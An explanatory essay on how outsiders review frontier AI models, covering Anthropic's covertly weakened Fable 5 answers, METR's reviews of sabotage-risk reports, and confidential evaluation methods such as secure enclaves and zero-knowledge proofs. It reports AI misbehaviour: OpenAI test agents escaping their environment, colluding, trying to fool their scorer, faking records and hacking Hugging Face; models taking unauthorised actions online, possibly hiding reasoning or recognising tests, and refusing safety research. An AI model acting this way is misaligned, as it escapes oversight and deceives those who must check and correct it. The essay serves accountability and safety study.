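Anthropic also disclosed biological risks. It paired six biologists with AI experts and asked each pair to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three pairs had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all the specialist pairs, which suggests that the model can partly replace rare expertise. The same ability could help someone design a weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that a determined and well-resourced state would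 have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

Anthropic said much less about how it built the model. *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data, and training methods as undisclosed.

Duncan (2026) reported that the US government forced the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Anthropic later restored them and kept the two-form arrangement for their successors, which it presents in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

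### The hidden safeguard

Another of Fable 5's safeguards targeted people building their own leading AI models. The system card originally said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would answer these users' requests itself, but less well than it could, rather than hand them to another model.

Anthropic said it could do this by altering the user's request before the model processed it, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

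Anthropic justified the restriction as a safety measure, because it did not want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. It also had a commercial interest, since those developers are its competitors. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the 319-page card, but users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that people who usually side with Anthropic on safety joined it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for others, so AI would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened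 the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. The revised card of 11 June describes a safeguard that works like the others, by refusing the request or passing it to Opus. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but thought it would be much better to drop the restriction altogether. Howard's objection still applies, since Anthropic kept the power to decide who gets help with AI research.

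The episode shows that a company can be open about a model's risks and still conceal how it restricts the model. Fable 5's card included extensive evidence about biological weapons and misbehaviour, but none of it would have helped a programmer understand why they got a poor answer. The concealment could also have damaged safety research. A university group trying to measure how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development, for example, might have received deliberately weakened answers and concluded that the model was less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it was. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that developers should give guarantees about how they alter a model in use, and take those guarantees as seriously as their published descriptions of how it should behave.

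Visible restrictions also let users notice mistakes. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered a switch to the older model. Goldman quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as finding the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Users could make such complaints because they saw the switch happen. A biologist whose harmless request set off the hidden safeguard would just have thought that Fable 5 was bad at the task.

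In the revised card's list of changes, Anthropic notes that it replaced the first version of the safeguard but does not mention that this version had been hidden from users. Readers can find the original paragraph only in old copies of the card or in quotations such as Willison's.

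## Outside reviewers with access to confidential material

Anthropic's most direct evidence that human researchers caused Mythos Preview's sudden improvement was also the evidence it was least able to publish. A company in this position can show the material to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement and let them tell the public whether it supports the company's claims. The public then has to trust the outsiders, which is easier if they have no product to sell. The review's value depends on what the reviewers see and what they may publish.

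### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

An auditor with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, argues that every audit needs at least this level of access because it produces concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. The tests are also easy to repeat. An auditor could ask a hospital's chatbot thousands of questions about drug doses without knowing what kind of model answers them.

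The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is harder to defend for models such as Mythos Preview that may detect signs that they are being tested.

White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights and the calculations that produce its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that this lets auditors attack the model more effectively, retrain it and interpret its behaviour more thoroughly. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, including training data and internal test results. It also calls for auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers can't interpret an audit without knowing this.

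Reviewers cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether training taught it to hide its reasoning. If a developer penalises written reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or may just stop mentioning it, and its text would look equally innocent in either case. White-box tests might find traces of the difference, but the direct way to learn whether the developer applied such a penalty is to check how it trained the model.

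In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked for details, and Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. METR could not have learned this by questioning Opus 4. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

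The scoring error in Mythos Preview's training raised the same concern. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report covers another case in which written reasoning was exposed to grading pressure.

### What Anthropic showed METR

The 2025 review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full sabotage report, a critique of it by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from its tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that the model had never been seen doing badly on a test on purpose. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

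A company could answer falsely, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a good way to calm fears that developers lie about their safety tests. The method is good, but METR had interviewed only one employee when it published, and that employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models.

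METR has since gained access to models that the public can't use. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw reasoning. An auditor who relied on public APIs would miss such models. For example, Anthropic's August report covers one that Zvi describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use.

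### Who judged the redactions

Anthropic decided what to cut from its public reports, and METR could say whether the cuts were justified. In 2025 Anthropic showed METR the full and public versions of the sabotage report and asked for public comments on the differences. METR found that the cuts were small, that Anthropic had marked each one, and that the stated reasons were sound. Most of the cuts concerned how Anthropic trains its models. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the removed information about how its models differed, because METR's conclusions depended on it, and Anthropic added some detail.

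METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, giving intellectual property as the reason for four and "public safety reasons" for the fifth. Readers of that version could not have judged these cuts for themselves. METR accepted the labels overall, but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It would have preferred a different label for the fifth because operational security was also at stake. METR thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

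METR checked only the cuts that Anthropic had marked. It did not assess whether Anthropic should also have published what it told METR in private messages. In one message, Anthropic said there were methodological problems with its test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The public learned of this because METR mentioned it in the review.

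Another Anthropic report, from February 2026, had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and an internal survey. The number of redactions would therefore be a poor measure of how much of the evidence a company has kept secret.

### Where METR disagreed

METR generally accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but it often found the argument for it weak. In 2025 it thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by a kind of instinct, without writing any reasoning about them. In March 2026 it objected that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial tests. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment, and METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain".

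The clearest dispute concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, the company's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Three employees initially said the model would probably be able to do the job within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

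METR also saw the questionnaire, which Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40%. Outsiders already knew from the system card that the sample was small and that five people had changed their answers, but METR found the problem with the scale by reading the questions.

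METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence for the quality of Anthropic's argument.

The disagreement with the most serious consequences came in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. METR had seen a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. The review is good evidence for Shevlane's reply to the first objection. The public cannot examine Anthropic's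 research secrets, but it can now read the opinion of an outsider who has examined some of them and does not fully agree with the company.

### Government tests and a missed incident

Governments also test restricted models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The institute ran the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute made this public on 4 August.

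A customer using Fable 5 could not have run this test, because the classifiers would have blocked much of the work. Removing the safeguards shows what the model itself tends to do, and a live connection removes some of the artificial features that may reveal that it is being tested. The connection also exposes real computers to the model, so a tester needs more than the developer's permission to do this responsibly.

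Other reviewers can also follow up on the institute's findings. Its tests had shown that older Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6, and METR at first objected that nobody had explained it. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic gave it an explanation in private, which the public has not seen.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan left some transcripts out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR,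 and that the missing transcripts contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Preparing for an outside review uncovered an incident before the reviewers had read anything. But the fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that METR reviewed in March. METR's confidence in its March conclusion rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January case happened in a test, so METR was still correct about public use, but the case would have been relevant to its review. Anthropic could not tell METR about the case because it had not yet noticed it.

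### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and the reviewers published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

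METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of a review at OpenAI. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at the company's offices. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which had proposed the one about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

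OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the reviewers back twice, for a total of six days. The extra time improved the evidence considerably. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the third visit, OpenAI had added a set of 1,196, which covered nearly every agent that had used the main message board during the period.

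The reviewers checked this by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although some transcripts had gaps. Other auditors could use this kind of check whenever a company selects the records they see.

The analysis found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents had also faked parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though the reviewers found only small trials of the technique.

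About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The reviewers also used Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. Sol made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first Sol analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

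METR acknowledges it cannot rule out that Sol lied. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different models for important reviews, partly to reduce the risk of collusion. OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's model read its transcripts, but an open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could have done a second review.

The agreement also excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a fuller investigation would require searching the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, running experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. Without the access needed for this work, the reviewers could describe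 what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but could say little about why OpenAI's models came to behave this way.

### Invitations, money and time

All of METR's reviews depended on an invitation or on the company's cooperation. A company that expects a bad result can decline, and the companies that most need a review may be the least likely to agree to one. Depending on invitations can also influence what reviewers write. METR acknowledges in a footnote that, while drafting the OpenAI analysis, it knew the analysis might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure shows that reviewers may soften a report even when the company hasn't asked them to.

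Payment is less of a problem here. METR is funded mostly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 during the OpenAI inquiry. That would be a large gift to a university group, but METR's *Updates* lists new funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably have paid. It would still have needed OpenAI's help, because OpenAI raised the limits on how fast the reviewers could use Sol and switched off filters that had been blocking their work.

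Short deadlines limit what reviewers can check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) described their work for METR as "relatively lightweight", because they had seen only the internal version of the report. Other projects had more time. METR's list of updates includes two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and both found new weaknesses.

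Companies also have a legitimate reason to admit few reviewers, since each one adds another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Control over publication

Anthropic had some control over the text of every METR review, but the terms changed over time.

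| Review | What METR saw besides the public report | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal critique, test data, written answers, interviews | Checked it before publication and changed nothing |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Five cut passages, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one point |
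| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal critique | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| October 2026, misaligned behaviour | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

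Anthropic never used its veto on a review that METR published, but readers cannot know how much the possibility of a veto influenced the drafts. METR wrote in March that it wanted to move towards terms that allow redactions but no general veto. The terms it lists for the November review fit that aim and also let METR state whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had removed.

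OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the analysis of its agents, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one to protect its intellectual property, so the reviewers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. Readers can't see what was removed, but the reviewers state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

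A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post of the analysis, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter contrasted this with the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which doesn't need an airline's permission to publish. If companies won't voluntarily grant similar access and editorial independence, the commenter wants a law that requires them to after sufficiently serious incidents.

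METR had taken a more favourable view in the analysis itself. It described OpenAI as very forthcoming and thought the company had set a good precedent by bringing outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way. Both views can be right, since the inquiry produced far more information than OpenAI was obliged to disclose, and a company that disliked the precedent could refuse the next inquiry.

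Standards for auditors would make voluntary reviews easier to judge. METR already follows the main recommendation of Bucknall and colleagues by describing its access, its methods and the company's control over the text. But METR does this by choice, and another reviewer could accept worse terms without mentioning them. A common rule could require every reviewer to disclose this information, along with any payment or free services.

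Legal protection matters most for people whom no company has invited. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in a model may fear losing access or, even with an open-weight model, being sued. Employees know more than any outside reviewer and also need protection to contradict their employer. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any of its staff had made a whistleblowing complaint about the sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no complaints of broken rules on sabotage risk, but METR had no other source to confirm this.

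## Testing a model without revealing it

Companies that admit reviewers under confidentiality agreements still worry about leaks, and evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too. A developer that sees the questions in a safety test may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model could then score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Researchers have been working on ways to test a model while both sides keep their secrets.

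### Structured transparency

The general idea is to reveal an answer without revealing the data behind it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this structured transparency in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has it to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose reaction shows whether a suitcase contains explosives without anyone having to look through the traveller's clothes and medicines. Similarly, a secret ballot lets the public learn the vote count but not how any one person voted.

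Most information is hard to share for one purpose only, because whoever receives a copy can usually do what they like with it. It is also often hard to prove one fact without revealing others. A driver's licence proves that its owner is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows everything else on the card, and a doorman wouldn't accept the birth date cut out of it. An overseer can look at everything and vouch for the one fact that matters, but then someone has to oversee the overseer. METR acts as such an overseer when it reviews Anthropic's confidential reports.

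The 2020 paper breaks structured transparency down into five guarantees. For a test of an AI model, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Input privacy:** the evaluator can't see the weights, and the developer can't see the questions.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work backwards from the result to the weights or the questions.
- **Input verification:** the developer really supplied the model it named.
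- **Output verification:** the score came from running the agreed test on that model.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the arrangement without the consent of the others.

Privacy and verification usually conflict because the obvious way to check a model's test score is to rerun the test, which requires access to both the model and the questions.

### Running a researcher's code remotely

In the simplest version of this, which Shevlane suggested, outsiders send the developer a program to run. This is known as remote execution, and the nonprofit OpenMined makes free software for it called PySyft. With PySyft, the owner of confidential data publishes a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher writes a program that works on the mock version and submits it. The owner reads the program, runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

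OpenMined first tried this with social media companies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project under the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online. Outside researchers used data on which videos the French platform Dailymotion had shown people, without seeing the data itself. Twitter and LinkedIn took part in similar trials. EleutherAI, a research group, later hosted a language model's unpublished training dataset and let outsiders run code to examine it for safety purposes. This use is promising because OpenAI and Anthropic disclose so little about their training data.

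Remote execution requires the researcher to trust the owner to run the program honestly and on the real data. The owner also sees the program, including any test questions in it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside evaluation are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's secrets.

### How a secure enclave works

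A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code on data that the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature was made with those numbers. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that read the memory would find only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

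Encryption doesn't protect the data if the program inside the enclave sends it somewhere else. So that others can check the program, the enclave computes a hash of all its software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does, and signs it with the chip's key. If the software is open source and always builds the same way, anyone can build it, compute the expected hash, and compare it with the signed one.

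Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use this to run a test:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. One of them rents an enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privileges.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed hash.
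4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
5. Each uploads its real files and code through an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on, or to both. Then it shuts down.

Step 6 is awkward because the code itself may contain secrets. But a language model's code consists mostly of standard mathematical operations from public software libraries, and the secret is in how the developer combines them. The developer can black out the sensitive lines, and a program then checks that those lines use only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, even without knowing what it calculates. The evaluator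 can hide parts of the scoring code in the same way.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined tested an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial that used nothing confidential. GPT-2, which anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's confidential model, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio for the institute's confidential test. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 chip and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

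The test ran successfully. With everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run. Moving files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter a great deal for an unreleased Claude model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its central goal because neither side had put a real secret into the enclave.

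*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported on 27 August that Google had let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety test maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own confidential questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

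The AVERI test used one H100 chip and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers outside the enclave, so the full answers left it, not just a score. According to OpenMined, Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. *Double Blind Evals* does not report how Gemini scored in either test. It provides evidence that the method works on a real commercial model, but no evidence about whether that model is safe.

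The protection was also weaker than in the design. Rebuilding the model's code from public components would have taken Google's engineers too long, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the report on what software was running.

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In 2024 the cloud company was Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the test. In 2026 Google owned both the model and the cloud, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. AVERI was still probably better off than with an ordinary API, which would have given Google the questions in readable form. A future test could use another company's cloud if Google were willing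 to put its weights there.

In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreement covers tests in which the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which hides them but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this. The developer runs the model on them and sends back the score, along with a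 proof that the committed weights produced it.

The order prevents the developer from training the model on the test before committing. But the developer eventually sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next test. An enclave can keep the same questions secret for years.

The proofs have become much faster, though they are still slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, say that proving a computation usually takes at least 1,000 times as much work as doing it. They cite an earlier system, zkLLM, which took about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion. These times are for a text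 of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, on one Nvidia A100 chip. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second.

Making the commitment takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, but the developer has to do it only once. This would take about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model and, if the time keeps growing at the same rate, around four hours for a model with 100 billion parameters. Each test question needs its own proof, so a test with 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model, although a developer could divide the work among many chips.

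Liang and colleagues estimated these figures by timing the main operations separately, using made-up numbers in place of real weights, and adding up the results. They did not prove a real model's score from start to finish, so the true figures may differ. Their method also works on a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the model that customers use.

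| | Remote execution | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer see the test? | Yes | No | Yes, after committing to the weights |
| Whom or what must the evaluator trust? | The developer | The chip manufacturer, the cloud company and any code nobody inspected | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Most advanced trial | Study of an unpublished training dataset | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Timings of separate operations, up to 13 billion parameters |
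| Extra computing | Almost none | Less than 5%, by Nvidia's 2023 figure | Typically 1,000 times or more |

For now, enclaves are the only one of the three that can keep both sides' secrets at a reasonable cost, but they are still unproven on larger models. The machine in AVERI's test had one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the leading models need many such chips working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal information about a model's design.

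### How much a test result can reveal

An enclave test can reveal very little of a model, though a company might refuse even this kind of test for fear that the results would expose its model. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. A test that gives a pass or fail for each of 1,000 questions reveals at most 1,000 bits, which is one bit for every 1.6 billion in the weights. An evaluator who ran such a test every day would need over four million years to copy the model, even if every test revealed 1,000 new bits of the weights.

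If the evaluator receives only the number of passes on 1,000 questions, there are 1,001 possible results, so the result fits in fewer than ten bits. The full answers, at 4,000 characters each and eight bits per character, come to 32 million bits, which is still only 0.002% of the size of the weights.

But the calculation limits only the amount of information that gets out, not its value. A competitor has little use for 1,000 random bits of a model's weights, but it might pay a lot to learn whether the developer used a particular training technique, which takes only one bit to convey. Ten bits are enough to identify one recipe out of 1,024. A dishonest evaluator could write scoring code that leaks such a secret disguised as test results, so the developer has good reason to read the code before approving it.

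Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an ordinary API can leak details of a model's design. They paid for queries, as any customer could, and recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's older models. This also revealed the models' width, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token internally. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder. A model's width normally fits into 16 bits, so 1,000 pass or fail results, at one bit each, could hold 62 such numbers.

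### Copying a model through its API

The larger threat in 2026 is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, and get a model with some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a September news report, describes a single campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese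 AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies made similar accusations that month.

The accusations are disputed. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He considers distillation a normal technique and thinks Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have accused the American companies of training on other people's data without permission.

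Tian is right that the technique is normal, but that doesn't answer the charge of using thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had, such as internet addresses and account data, but didn't publish the records. It wrote that distillation costs a fraction of what independent development does, but gave no amount. It also didn't measure how much distillation had improved the Chinese models. EconoTimes notes that the published figures don't show how important distillation is to China's AI industry as a whole.

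A company that sells access to a model has already accepted far more exposure than a test in an enclave would add. At 4,000 characters per answer, the 16 million answers in these campaigns would hold about half a trillion bits, or 16,000 times as much as the 1,000 full answers in the example above. The objection is stronger for an unreleased model, since competitors have no other way to learn from its answers.

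Anthropic responded with software that looks for suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on some types of account, and warnings to other companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for honest customers. These defences could hinder outside safety research. Anthropic looks for many repetitive requests about a narrow subject, and a university group that sends a model 10,000 similar questions about poisons would match that pattern. The company might then block the group or, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, quietly weaken the answers. An enclave would avoid this problem if the evaluator could check that the same defences were not running inside it.

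### What the tools cannot prove

A score from an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof applies to the weights that were tested, and doesn't show that customers get the same weights. Anchuri and colleagues discuss "fairwashing", in which a company gives auditors an unbiased model and its customers a biased one. To rule this out, someone has to check the model customers use as well as the one tested.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit in an enclave, which signs the results, and listing them in a public registry. The paper tests a prototype on Meta's Llama 3.1. Users could then check that they are talking to the model that passed, but only if the company also ran its ordinary service in enclaves. Zero-knowledge proofs could also allow this check, and *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs of a few kilobytes per layer that a user can check against the model's announced identity. But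 the company would have to produce new proofs for every answer, which would take many times more computation than the answer itself. Anchuri and colleagues describe a check that takes milliseconds because it covers only a few random paths through the network. However, it reveals some of the model's internal values, so it doesn't suit a company that wants to keep the model secret.

Besides the weights, the check would have to cover the filters, the instructions and anything else that affects the answer. A company changes these much more often than it changes the weights. A registry that listed only the weights would treat Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model, despite their different safeguards. It would also have missed Fable 5's hidden safeguard in cases where that safeguard worked by rewriting the user's request.

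Scoring a model's answers in an enclave cannot settle every question about safety. For example, somebody has to read and judge Anthropic's confidential evidence about why Mythos Preview improved so suddenly, because no enclave can turn that evidence into a score. Even a perfectly secure test would help little if the questions were bad or if the model recognised them as a test.

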